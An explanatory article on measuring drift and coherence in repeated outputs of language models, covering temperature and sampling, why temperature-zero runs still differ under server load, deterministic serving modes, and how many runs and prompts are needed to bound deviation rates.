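# Drift and coherence as measures of how stable a generative model's outputs are

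## What drift and coherence mean for repeated outputs

Drift and coherence are properties of a set of outputs that a generative model produces for the same task. Drift is the measured distance between the outputs, or between the outputs and a reference, when someone repeats a run or changes its conditions. Coherence is how compatible the outputs are in meaning. Both matter because a generative model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can answer the same question in several ways, and a person who asks once sees only one answer.

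### How one prompt yields many outputs

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a language model as a network that takes the text so far and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After "So long and thanks for", the book's example model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until it reaches an end marker. If one run draws "all" and the next draws "the", every later step starts from a different text, and the two outputs can end up very different. Image generators also involve chance. For example, a diffusion model turns random noise into a picture step by step, so the picture changes when the noise does.

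Temperature is the setting that controls how random each draw is. The network first computes a raw score u for every token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities after dividing each score by the temperature τ:

p(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

Jurafsky and Martin work through an example in their chapter *Large Language Models*, with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for the four words. At τ = 1, the formula gives the probabilities above. At τ = 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 and the probability of "that" falls to 0.02. At τ = 0.1, the probability of "all" is 0.95. The formula is undefined at τ = 0, so by convention a temperature of zero means the system always takes the most probable token.

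Models often return different text for the same prompt even at temperature zero, which in theory gives the same text every time. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt to two models 20 or 30 times at temperature zero, and both returned more than one wording for some prompts. Users also cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any value other than the default, and a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* posted a similar error from GPT-5 nano, which accepts only a temperature of 1.

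### Ten answers about a bridge

A run is one complete call of the model. Each run produces one candidate output, which is one of several outputs for the same task before anyone has chosen or used any of them. Suppose a fictional bridge opened in 1934, and someone asks a model for the year it opened in ten separate runs with the same prompt.

| Candidate output | Runs | Year given |
|---|---|---|
| "1932" | 2 | 1932 |
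| "It opened in 1932." | 2 | 1932 |
| "The bridge opened in 1932." | 1 | 1932 |
| "1932, I believe." | 1 | 1932 |
| "1934" | 2 | 1934 |
| "It opened in 1934." | 1 | 1934 |
| "1930" | 1 | 1930 |

The agreement rate is the share of runs that give the most common answer. Six of the ten runs give 1932, so the rate is 0.6. A majority vote, which takes the most common answer as final, would therefore return 1932, which is two years off, even though three runs give the right year. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) offers a helpful way to picture this by treating a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, instead of a holder of one coherent view.

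The six outputs that give 1932 use four wordings, so their text drifts while their meaning stays the same, and all six can be true together. The full set of ten is not coherent, because it gives three opening years for a bridge that has only one. Stability means low drift and high coherence under stated conditions. Stability alone does not show that the outputs are correct. The conditions are part of the result, since the 0.6 applies to one model, one prompt and one temperature. Rewording the prompt from "When did the bridge open?" to "Which year did the bridge open?" is a perturbation, a deliberate change to the input that should leave the right answer unchanged.

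### Other uses of the two words

Researchers have no standard definition of drift or coherence. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 on the related term "consistency" and found that authors often define it to suit their own study or leave it undefined, and that some of the definitions contradict each other. *Semantic Substrate Dynamics Theory* (2026) argues that drift has the same problem, because separate lines of work use the name for different quantities, which makes their results hard to compare. The definition in *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs* (2025) seems close to the one used here but is still loose. It calls responses consistent if they are identical or "sufficiently similar", and it groups repeats of one prompt with rewordings of it.

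The older use of "drift" in machine learning concerns data that change over time. Holdsworth, Belcic and Stryker (2024), in *What is model drift?*, define model drift as a loss of performance that follows a change in the data or in the relation between inputs and outputs. One of their examples is a website that young people adopt first and older people join later, so a model of the early users fits the later ones poorly. The survey *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) gives the formal condition for one variety, concept drift: P_t(X, y) ≠ P_{t+1}(X, y), where X is the input, y the output to predict, and P_t their joint distribution at time t. This kind of drift does not require randomness in the model, since a program that always returns the same output for the same input can still go out of date. In the bridge example, by contrast, the answers vary even though the facts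 do not change.

Some papers use "drift" for other kinds of change. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures "persona drift", a shift in a model's manner over a long coding session. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies how far training moves a model's written reasoning away from ordinary human language.

"Coherence" most often describes a single text. The grading instructions in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) define it as intelligibility, readable grammar, connected ideas and a consistent train of thought. A passage can fail this test as a whole even if each sentence reads well, and *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) proposes a metric for that case. Two answers to the same question, "It opened in 1932." and "It opened in 1934.", are each fully coherent by this standard, even though they contradict each other. *An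 Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) applies the word to repeated outputs, which is the sense used here. It has a second language model read 20 answers to one question together and sort them into groups of mutually compatible answers.

Probability theory uses the term in a sense closer to this one, calling a set of probability judgments coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. If a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain also 0.6, a bettor can sell it bets on both outcomes for 1.20 in total and pay out exactly 1.00 whatever the weather. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence as the largest profit such a bettor could guarantee. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models against the law of total probability and found that persistent incoherence was a sign of error. That result concerns numerical forecasts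 and does not necessarily apply to repeated answers about a date.

### Three choices behind every measure

To measure drift or coherence, researchers have to decide what to repeat or change, what to compare, and how to summarise the comparisons. Two studies that differ in any of these decisions can report different figures for the same model.

Repeating one prompt shows the effect of random token choice, along with any variation from the servers that run the model. Measuring other effects requires a different experiment. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) splits the variation in a set of outputs into parts due to token sampling, the phrasing of the prompt, the choice of model, and the model's version and date, plus interactions among them. The scheme is general, though the paper's data all come from questions about brands. In Nicholson's tests of GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, the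 average word overlap between two outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.89 when the prompt was repeated exactly and 0.63 when its wording varied slightly. At temperature 0.7, exact repeats of the prompt gave an overlap of 0.52. Some measures combine several sources of variation. For example, the consistency rate in the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) covers agreement across different prompts and across different random seeds.

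A model's outputs can change over time even if the user changes nothing. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same investment task under the same model name twice, a year apart. The model awarded extra money to founders from elite universities both times, but the second premium was about four fifths the size of the first. Facchini calls it "version drift" when the provider changes how it serves a model, and "product drift" when the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind a name.

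A comparison can use the characters of the outputs, an answer extracted from them, their meaning, or the model's internal state. The ten outputs in the bridge example form 45 pairs, of which 3 match character by character and 18 give the same year. A comparison of meaning might or might not count "1932" and "1932, I believe." as a match, since the second gives the same year with less confidence. *SAHOO* (2026) tracks meaning, vocabulary and formatting separately because a model can drift in one and stay stable in another. Comparing internal states requires more access to the model than most users have. For example, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tracks how the likelihood of a text and the network's internal representations change between model versions.

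There are three common ways to summarise repeated outputs. The first is their distance from a reference. For image models, *The Drift Kernel* (2026) uses the expected squared distance between an original picture and the output when the model is told to leave the picture unchanged. The second is an average over all pairs of outputs, which Novikova and colleagues found to be the usual practice. The third is the spread of the outputs across groups, as in semantic entropy, which is zero when all the outputs have the same meaning.

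In the bridge example, drift is 0.7 when the reference is 1934, because seven of the ten runs give a different year. It is 0.4 when the reference is 1932. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 27 disagree, which gives an average of 0.6, and the runs fall into groups of six, three and one. Because 1934 is the correct year, the 0.7 is also the error rate. Comparing pairs or grouping runs doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so both methods can be used on questions nobody has answered yet, but neither can reveal an error on which all the runs agree.

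### Stability and correctness

The next table crosses stability with correctness, counting a set of runs as correct if its most common answer is right.

| | Correct | Not correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | All ten runs give 1934 | All ten runs give 1932 |
| Not stable | Four runs give 1934, three give 1932, three give 1930 | Six runs give 1932, three give 1934, one gives 1930 |

If a model answers 1932 in all ten runs when the correct answer is 1934, it has made a self-consistent error, meaning that it repeats the same wrong answer in every run. The agreement rate is 1, as it would be if all ten answers were 1934. Any measure based only on whether the answers match would give both sets the same score.

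*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance, the part that comes from scatter, and calls variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". One of the versions used in the paper is based on squared error. For the bridge, each answer becomes a list with a 1 for the year given and a 0 for the other two years. A wrong answer then lies at a squared distance of 2 from the right one, so seven wrong answers in ten make an average error of 1.4. The average of the ten lists is 0.6 for 1932, 0.3 for 1934 and 0.1 for 1930. Its squared distance from the right list is 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.86, which is the bias part. The remaining 0.54 is variance, so error-incoherence is 0.54 / 1.4, or about 0.39. If all ten answers were 1932, error-incoherence would be zero, even though the average error would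 rise to 2. Calculating error-incoherence requires the right answer, unlike coherence in the sense used here.

Real test results include all four cases. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, reworded benchmark problems without changing the answers, then compared a model's correctness on the original and reworded versions. On 500 grade-school mathematics problems, Phi-4 was right on every version of 38.2% and wrong on every version of 0.8%. It was right on the original but wrong on at least one rewording for 55.2%, and wrong on the original but right on at least one rewording for 5.8%. On a set of harder problems, Mistral-7B was right on every version of none and wrong on every version of 53.4%. The test for stability is strict, because problems had about 20 rewordings on average and a single flip counted as a failure. It also records only whether each answer is right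 or wrong, so a model that gave a different wrong answer each time would still count as stable.

Accuracy is a poor measure of stability. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) repeated multiple-choice tests ten times on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each model's overall score barely changed between runs, but models with almost the same score differed widely in how consistently they answered a given question.

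A stability score may still help to pick out wrong answers if right ones tend to be more stable. In the table, however, the unstable set with the wrong majority has a higher agreement rate (0.6) than the unstable set with the right majority (0.4). To measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones over many questions, researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUROC of 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

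## Setting up the repeated runs

Anyone who wants to measure the drift or coherence of a real model's outputs has to settle the conditions before the first run, in this order:

1. State the question and what counts as a deviation.
2. Fix the model version and every setting.
3. Choose what varies between runs and hold the rest constant.
4. Choose the number of prompts and the number of runs for each.
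5. Log every request and every output in full.

### The question and the settings

Repeated runs need a more specific question than "Is the model stable?", which is too vague to test. To measure how often a user who asks again on the same day will get a different year, the runs should use the ordinary service, with all its variation left in, and be spread over a day. Everything except random token choice should be held fixed if the aim is to measure how much that choice affects the year.

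Which differences count also depends on the question. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, advise naming, before any run starts, the properties that later steps will use, and treating two outputs as equivalent if they match on those properties. Their examples for a program written by a model include tested behaviour, new dependencies and security findings. For the bridge, the only such property is the year.

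A model's name may not identify a single version. A dated name such as gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 does, while a general name such as gpt-5.1 can move to a newer version. Anthropic also uses undated names that stay fixed to one version, such as claude-opus-5. The defaults for settings that the tester leaves out can also change between models. A request with no thinking setting runs without thinking on Claude Opus 4.8 but with it on Claude Opus 5. Thinking counts towards the limit on output length, so an answer from Claude Opus 5 may be cut off early.

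According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can set the temperature only when reasoning effort is "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. Repeated runs on those two models therefore cannot use temperature zero, so their outputs mix variation from sampling with variation from every other source.

Software between the tester and the model can change a setting without warning. OpenRouter passes requests on to many providers' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that it ignores any temperature sent for that model. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) explains that the client library used to drop an explicit temperature of zero for Claude models, which then ran at the default of about 1.0. In both cases a tester would record a temperature that the model never used.

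### Sampling

A tester can isolate the effect of sampling by keeping the input and arithmetic identical and changing only the seed, a number that fixes the random draws. The serving program SGLang accepts a seed for each request. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that SGLang uses the seed to compute a small random amount for each token, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. The same scores and seed always give the same token, even above temperature zero.

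Without seeds, a tester can estimate how much drift comes from sampling by comparing repeats at temperature zero with repeats at the temperature of interest. By that comparison, sampling accounted for most of the drift in Nicholson's tests of GPT-4o mini at temperature 0.7. Some drift remained at temperature zero, and it needs another explanation.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical text

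Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the scores the server computes can still depend on how busy the server is.

The first step is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on its order. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230 and four 4s. Starting with 1,230 + 4 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and the other three 4s are lost the same way. Adding the 4s first gives 16, and 1,230 + 16 = 1,246, which rounds to 1,250. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

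Server load then changes the order of addition. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch grows when traffic is heavy. The work runs on kernels, small programs for the graphics processor (GPU), and in many kernels the batch size determines how a long sum is divided. In a large batch, each processor core can do one whole sum. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and add the partial results at the end. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on traffic.

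A user who repeats a request can get different outputs because the results depend on what other users send to the server, which that user does not control. If the server received exactly the same set of requests, it would return the same outputs again. People often blame the variation on cores that finish in a random order, but when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit.

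The difference between these sums can change the output when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Suppose the sum above is one token's score and another token scores 1,240. The model chooses the first token if its sum comes to 1,250 and the second if that sum comes to 1,230. A token with a clear lead is chosen either way, but a long output contains many choices, and changing one of them changes the text from which the model continues.

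The laboratory measured the effect in September 2025 by running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, at temperature zero and with outputs of 1,000 tokens. The runs produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the laboratory switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

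The experiment used only one prompt, and the first difference between its outputs was harmless, since Queens is part of New York City. But load can also change final answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on an SGLang server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of GPUs can also change outputs at temperature zero, especially in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

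### What deterministic serving offers and costs

People who run a model on their own machines can now remove most of this numerical variation. SGLang has a deterministic mode, and vLLM, another widely used serving program, has a batch-invariant mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the mode as a beta feature for certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors and lists the models its developers have tested. Users of a hosted service can't switch on such a mode themselves.

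Deterministic inference is slower. In the laboratory's own test, a standard vLLM server answered 1,000 short requests in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. When LMSYS launched SGLang's deterministic mode in September 2025, it reported an average slowdown of about 34% on a model with 8 billion parameters.

Later tests on larger models found greater slowdowns. Xin and colleagues ran two models, with 30 and 70 billion parameters, on four GPUs. The time per output token was 1.59 to 6.34 times the standard time in SGLang's mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times in vLLM's. Their own system, which keeps more of the fast kernels and fixes only the choices that depend on the batch, took 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard time. *CoRun* (2026) measured throughput, the amount of text a server produces in a given time, and found that batch-invariant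 operations cut it by up to 74%. A drift test of a few thousand short runs can usually tolerate such slowdowns, but a busy public service may not be able to.

The modes also do not cover every case. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both modes, each with two attention kernels, and checked whether the raw token scores for a prompt stayed identical when the batch changed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores matched in all 296 comparisons for all four combinations. On Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, they matched in 193 to 256 of the 296, depending on the combination. A mismatch in scores may not change the output text, but identical text is no longer guaranteed.

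Qin and colleagues also found mismatches on Gemma when the server reused stored work from an earlier request with the same opening. This can affect repeated runs because the first may process the prompt from scratch while later ones reuse its results. A tester can switch the reuse off or send one unrecorded request first. Before relying on a deterministic mode, it is also sensible to check it by running a few prompts alone and then again under heavy load.

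Deterministic serving removes one source of variation, which helps when studying another, but it is a poor guide to what users of an ordinary server will see. At temperature zero it also makes drift zero by construction, so 1,000 identical outputs give no more information about the model than one does, and any near-ties between the most likely tokens go undetected.

### Dates, retrieved passages and model updates

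Many services place a system prompt, instructions that the user may never see, before the user's message. It often includes the current date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same benchmark questions under every date in 2024 and changed nothing else. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy was 7.75 percentage points higher on the best date than on the worst on average, and 14.42 points higher for the most sensitive model.

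The gap between the two most extreme days of a year overstates the usual change from one day to the next, and standard deviations give a smaller estimate of the date's effect. For Llama 3.1 8B on a multiple-choice benchmark, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.78% of its mean across dates, 0.61% across batch sizes and 0.48% across types of GPU. Accuracy therefore varied at least as much with the date as with the numerical effects of batch size and GPU type, though the researchers compared them on only one model and one benchmark.

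Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no date that was consistently better, and they advise testers to remove the date from the template or to fix and report it. A tester who controls the model's system prompt can isolate the date's effect by changing only the date. If a provider adds the date on its own servers, the tester can finish all the runs within one calendar day to keep it fixed. Asking the model for today's date is a quick way to check whether it receives one.

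Some systems search a collection of documents and paste the results into the prompt. Two runs with the same question may receive the passages in a different order, or receive different passages because someone has updated the collection. Either difference changes the model's input, which alone may change its output. To exclude this, a tester saves the passages from one search and pastes the same text into every run. To measure the effect of order, the tester shuffles the saved passages and changes nothing else. A third set of runs with live searches adds the effect of changes in the passages themselves. Order may well affect the results, since shuffling the answer options in the multiple-choice test above moved accuracy about as much as changing the date did.

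Silent model updates are the hardest source to isolate, because the model's name stays the same. Some responses include a field called system_fingerprint, which OpenAI describes as representing the configuration of the servers behind the model, as quoted in a post in the forum thread *Seed param and reproducible output do not work*. A change in this field between two runs is a warning, but an unchanged field does not prove that nothing else changed.

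A better safeguard is to repeat a small set of control prompts in every session. If their outputs shift between Monday and Friday, something outside the experiment has probably changed, though the date itself may be the cause. When a test compares two conditions, such as two temperatures, alternating them within a session keeps an update from affecting only one.

### The number of runs

Suppose a tester saves a reference output and then makes ten more runs, all of which match it. If the true deviation rate is p, the chance of ten matches in a row is (1 − p)^10. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For n runs without a deviation, it is

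p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a deviation | 95% upper bound on the deviation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Ten matching runs are compatible with a model that deviates one time in four. For n matching runs, where n is at least 30, the upper bound on the deviation rate is approximately 3/n. If the first of the ten runs serves as the reference, only nine comparisons remain and the bound rises to 28%.

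The Feynman experiment shows how easily a small test can miss a rare output. "New York City" appeared in 0.8% of the runs. At that rate, ten runs have only about an 8% chance of including it at least once, and 100 runs have about a 55% chance.

The same caution applies to published repeats. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 at temperature zero twice on three benchmarks on each of seven days, and the two runs in each pair had identical scores. They conclude that this "strongly suggests" the model is deterministic on a given date. With 21 matching pairs, the upper bound on the share of pairs that would differ is still 13%. Each score covers many questions, so the evidence is stronger than the bound implies, but two runs can also get the same score with different answers.

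The formula assumes that the runs are independent, the rate is constant, and the tester chose n in advance. A tester who stops early when runs agree needs a different calculation. Ten calls made within one minute may all run under the same server load, so agreement among them is weaker evidence about ordinary use than agreement among ten calls spread over a day.

Small samples leave a similar uncertainty when deviations do occur. In the bridge example, six of ten runs gave 1932, and the exact 95% interval for the underlying share of runs giving that answer is 0.26 to 0.88.

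### More runs or more prompts

Extra runs of one prompt say more about that prompt and nothing about the others. If a test has m prompts with n runs each, the standard error of the average deviation rate is

SE = √(σ_b² / m + σ_w² / (m·n))

Here σ_b² is the variance of the deviation rate between prompts, and σ_w² is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. More runs per prompt shrink only the σ_w² term. If the average deviation rate is 0.2, with σ_b² = 0.04 and σ_w² = 0.12, a thousand runs spread over 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.023. The same number of runs on ten prompts gives 0.064, and unlimited runs on those prompts would only lower it to 0.063.

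Treating the thousand runs on ten prompts as independent would give a standard error of 0.013, about five times too small, because runs of the same prompt resemble each other. A common way to compute a confidence interval is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the result each time. To account for the similarity between runs, the bootstrap has to resample whole prompts, with all their runs.

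If two of ten prompts deviate from their references in all 100 runs and the other eight never do, the average rate is 0.2. Resampling single runs gives an interval of about 0.18 to 0.22, which is too narrow for a claim about prompts in general. Resampling prompts gives 0 to 0.5, which fairly reflects what ten prompts can establish. Rewordings of one question, or several questions about one document, should be resampled together as a group.

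If ten prompts with ten runs each show no deviations, the average deviation rate for those ten prompts is below 3.0% with 95% confidence. For a new prompt of the same kind, the chance of at least one deviation in ten runs could still be as high as 26%, because only ten prompts have been tried.

### What to record

A tester may not be able to repeat a run later. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down even the dated version gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 on 1 April 2027. Incomplete records are a problem too. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, cite a check of 18 software engineering papers that used OpenAI models and supplied their materials. Only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of those fully reproduced the original results. A useful record contains:

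- the question, the definition of a deviation, the reference output, and the planned numbers of prompts and runs, all written down before the first run
- the full text that the model received, including the system prompt, any date in it, and retrieved passages in their order
- the model name in the request and in the response, the provider, any service in between, and the fingerprint if there is one
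- the request exactly as the software sent it, with temperature, seed, reasoning effort and length limit, plus the documented default for anything left out
- the tools the model could use and its permissions
- for a model on the tester's own machines, the version of the weights, the numerical precision, the serving software and its mode, the attention kernel, the cache setting, the batch size, and the type and number of GPUs
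- the date, time and time zone of each run, and its place in the sequence
- every output in full, with a label for its prompt and the reason it ended, including refusals, errors, cut-off answers and retries
- the code that extracts answers, compares outputs and computes intervals

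## Measuring drift in wording and extracted answers

A tester who has saved the full outputs can compare their text, the words in them, or an answer extracted from each one. These comparisons can give different results for the same outputs, as the ten answers about the bridge show.

| Measure | How to compute it | Ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-output fraction | different texts, divided by runs | 7/10 = 0.70 |
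| Identical pairs | pairs that match character by character, divided by all pairs | 3/45 = 0.07 |
| Normalised edit distance | edits needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the longer text's length, averaged over pairs | 0.61 |
| Jaccard overlap | words in both texts, divided by words in either, averaged over pairs | 0.19 |
| Agreeing pairs | pairs that give the same year, divided by all pairs | 18/45 = 0.40 |

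Higher values mean more drift for the distinct-output fraction and the edit distance, and less drift for the other three.

### Comparing the text

The distinct-output fraction is useful when any change in the text matters, such as when a program checks a file against a stored copy. The fraction depends on the number of runs, since ten identical outputs score 0.1 and a hundred score 0.01. In Nicholson's tests at temperature zero, it was about 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. With 20 or 30 runs per prompt, 0.09 amounts to two or three different texts.

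The fraction of distinct texts also doesn't reflect how often each text appears. Ten outputs score 0.2 if nine are identical and one differs, or if they split evenly between two texts. Counting identical pairs separates the two cases, with 36 of 45 pairs matching in the first and 20 in the second.

Edit distance gives partial credit for texts that nearly match. The usual version, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

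d(s₁, s₂) = ED(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

Turning "It opened in 1932." into "It opened in 1934." takes one substitution in 18 characters, a distance of 0.06. Turning "1932" into "It opened in 1932." takes 14 insertions, a distance of 0.78. The year is the important difference, but across all ten answers, pairs that give the same year are farther apart on average (0.63) than pairs that give different years (0.59). Edit distance is a better choice when the amount of changed text is what matters, as when a lawyer has to reread every altered line of a standard contract.

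Jaccard overlap treats each output as a set of words, A and B, and ignores their order:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Ignoring capitals and punctuation, "It opened in 1932." and "The bridge opened in 1932." share three of their six distinct words, so their overlap is 0.5. The contradictory pair "It opened in 1932." and "It opened in 1934." scores higher, at 0.6. Word order can also reverse a meaning without changing the score. "The road opened before the bridge" and "The bridge opened before the road" have an overlap of 1. The measure works best on outputs that are sets. Żatuchin, for example, includes it among the measures for lists of recommended brands.

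### Comparing extracted answers

If a later step uses only the year, the tester should compare only the year. In the bridge example, 18 pairs then agree, while only 3 are identical. This comparison ignores everything else in the output, including the doubt in "1932, I believe."

The result also depends on the extraction rule. A rule that takes the first four-digit number would work on all ten answers, but it would return 1890 from "It replaced the 1890 ferry and opened in 1932." Some outputs, such as explanations, contain no short answer to extract, so comparing them requires grouping them by meaning.

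*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) introduced the total agreement rate, the share of questions in a set on which all N runs agree, whether or not the answer is right. TARr@N requires the raw text to be identical, and TARa@N requires only the same extracted answer. The bridge question would count as a failure on both.

TARa@N becomes stricter as N grows. If a model gives its usual answer in 95% of runs, independently each time, the chance that all five runs give it is 0.95^5, or about 77%, and the chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A TARa@5 from one study therefore cannot be compared with a TARa@10 from another.

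Atil and colleagues tested five models that are now old, among them GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B, on eight multiple-choice tasks. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed and made ten runs for each combination, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without. Accuracy on the same task still varied by up to 15% between runs. These are some of the agreement rates with examples in the prompt:

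| Task | Model | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Logical deduction | GPT-4o | 99.6% | 36.8% |
| Humorous edits of names | GPT-4o | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Professional accounting | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.1% | 76.6% |
| College mathematics | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| College mathematics | Mixtral 8x7B | 7.0% | 0.0% |

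On the task about humorous edits, none of the 250 questions got identical text from GPT-4o in all ten runs, but the model picked the same option every time for 95.2% of them. The drift in wording would rarely affect a program that uses only the chosen option, unless the new wording broke the code that extracts it.

Much of this variation is not visible in a run's overall score, so Atil and colleagues also measured the share of questions a model answered correctly in at least one of the ten runs and the share it answered correctly in all ten. On college mathematics, Mixtral had a median accuracy of 31.5%, but it answered 75% of the questions correctly at least once and only 3% in all ten runs.

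Longer outputs agreed less in both their text and their answers. When the researchers ran Llama 3 8B on their own processors, without the optimisations used on busy servers, its outputs became deterministic. This fits the earlier explanation involving server load and rounding.

The study's extraction code had many hard-coded rules, and at least one pair of results looks wrong. Identical texts must yield identical answers, so agreement on answers (TARa) can never be lower than agreement on text (TARr). But for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the humorous edits without examples, the published TARa is 95.6% and the TARr is 97.2%. Checking for this is an easy way to catch such errors.

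### Allowing for small differences in facts

Some outputs contain several important facts. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested models on three financial tasks: answering questions about banks' annual reports from retrieved passages, writing client summaries in a fixed format, and writing SQL database queries. They counted two outputs as identical only if their normalised edit distance was zero. They also counted "factual drift" if two outputs cited different sources or if corresponding numbers differed by more than 5%, a tolerance they chose to reflect accounting practice.

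A tolerance has to suit the quantity. The years 1932 and 1934 differ by about 0.1%, so they would count as the same answer under a 5% tolerance. Khatchadourian and Franco describe the tolerance as a percentage, but their formula applies 0.05 to the absolute difference between the numbers. Under the formula, 1932 and 1934 count as different answers, and so do revenues of $1,000,000.00 and $1,000,000.10.

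The study covered five models, three tasks and two temperatures with 16 runs for each combination, or 480 runs. These are the shares of identical outputs at temperature zero:

| Model | Questions on reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
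| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

With 16 runs, each figure is uncertain. The 95% interval is 80.6% to 100% for 16 matches out of 16, and 3.5% to 36.0% for GPT-OSS-120B's 12.5%. The gap between the small models and GPT-OSS-120B is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Drift also depended on the task. Raising the temperature to 0.2 left the two small models' database queries and summaries unchanged, but Qwen's identity rate on the report questions fell to 56.3%. When Khatchadourian and Franco varied the number of simultaneous requests at that temperature, the rate was 56% with one request, 94% with four and 56% with sixteen. This pattern looks more like noise from small samples than an effect of load.

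### Whether larger models drift more

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that consistency falls as models grow, and they recommend models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. Their table only partly supports that conclusion. On database queries, a model with 70 billion parameters was as consistent as the two small ones, so the only evidence of a decline there comes from GPT-OSS-120B. The models also differed in ways other than size. They came from different makers, and Qwen ran on a local machine while the other four ran on IBM's cloud.

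A fairer test compares models of different sizes from the same family, on the same prompts. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, did this for three families and got three different results:

- In the GPT-OSS family, the model with 120 billion parameters had an average overlap between runs of 0.39 and the one with 20 billion had 0.77, on 18 shared prompts. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.005).
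- In the Mistral family, the model with 675 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 8 billion, by 0.06 on 18 shared prompts. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.37).
- In the MiniMax family, the two models shared only two prompts, and both repeated themselves perfectly on each.

A larger model can therefore be much less repeatable than a smaller model in the same family, but there is no general rule. GPT-OSS-120B was the least repeatable model in both studies, so much of the apparent effect of size comes from one model. The GPT-OSS models write out their reasoning before they answer, which may give them more chances to diverge, though neither study tested this. Someone choosing a model for repeatability should measure repeatability on the intended task rather than infer it from size.

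### How firm a ranking of models is

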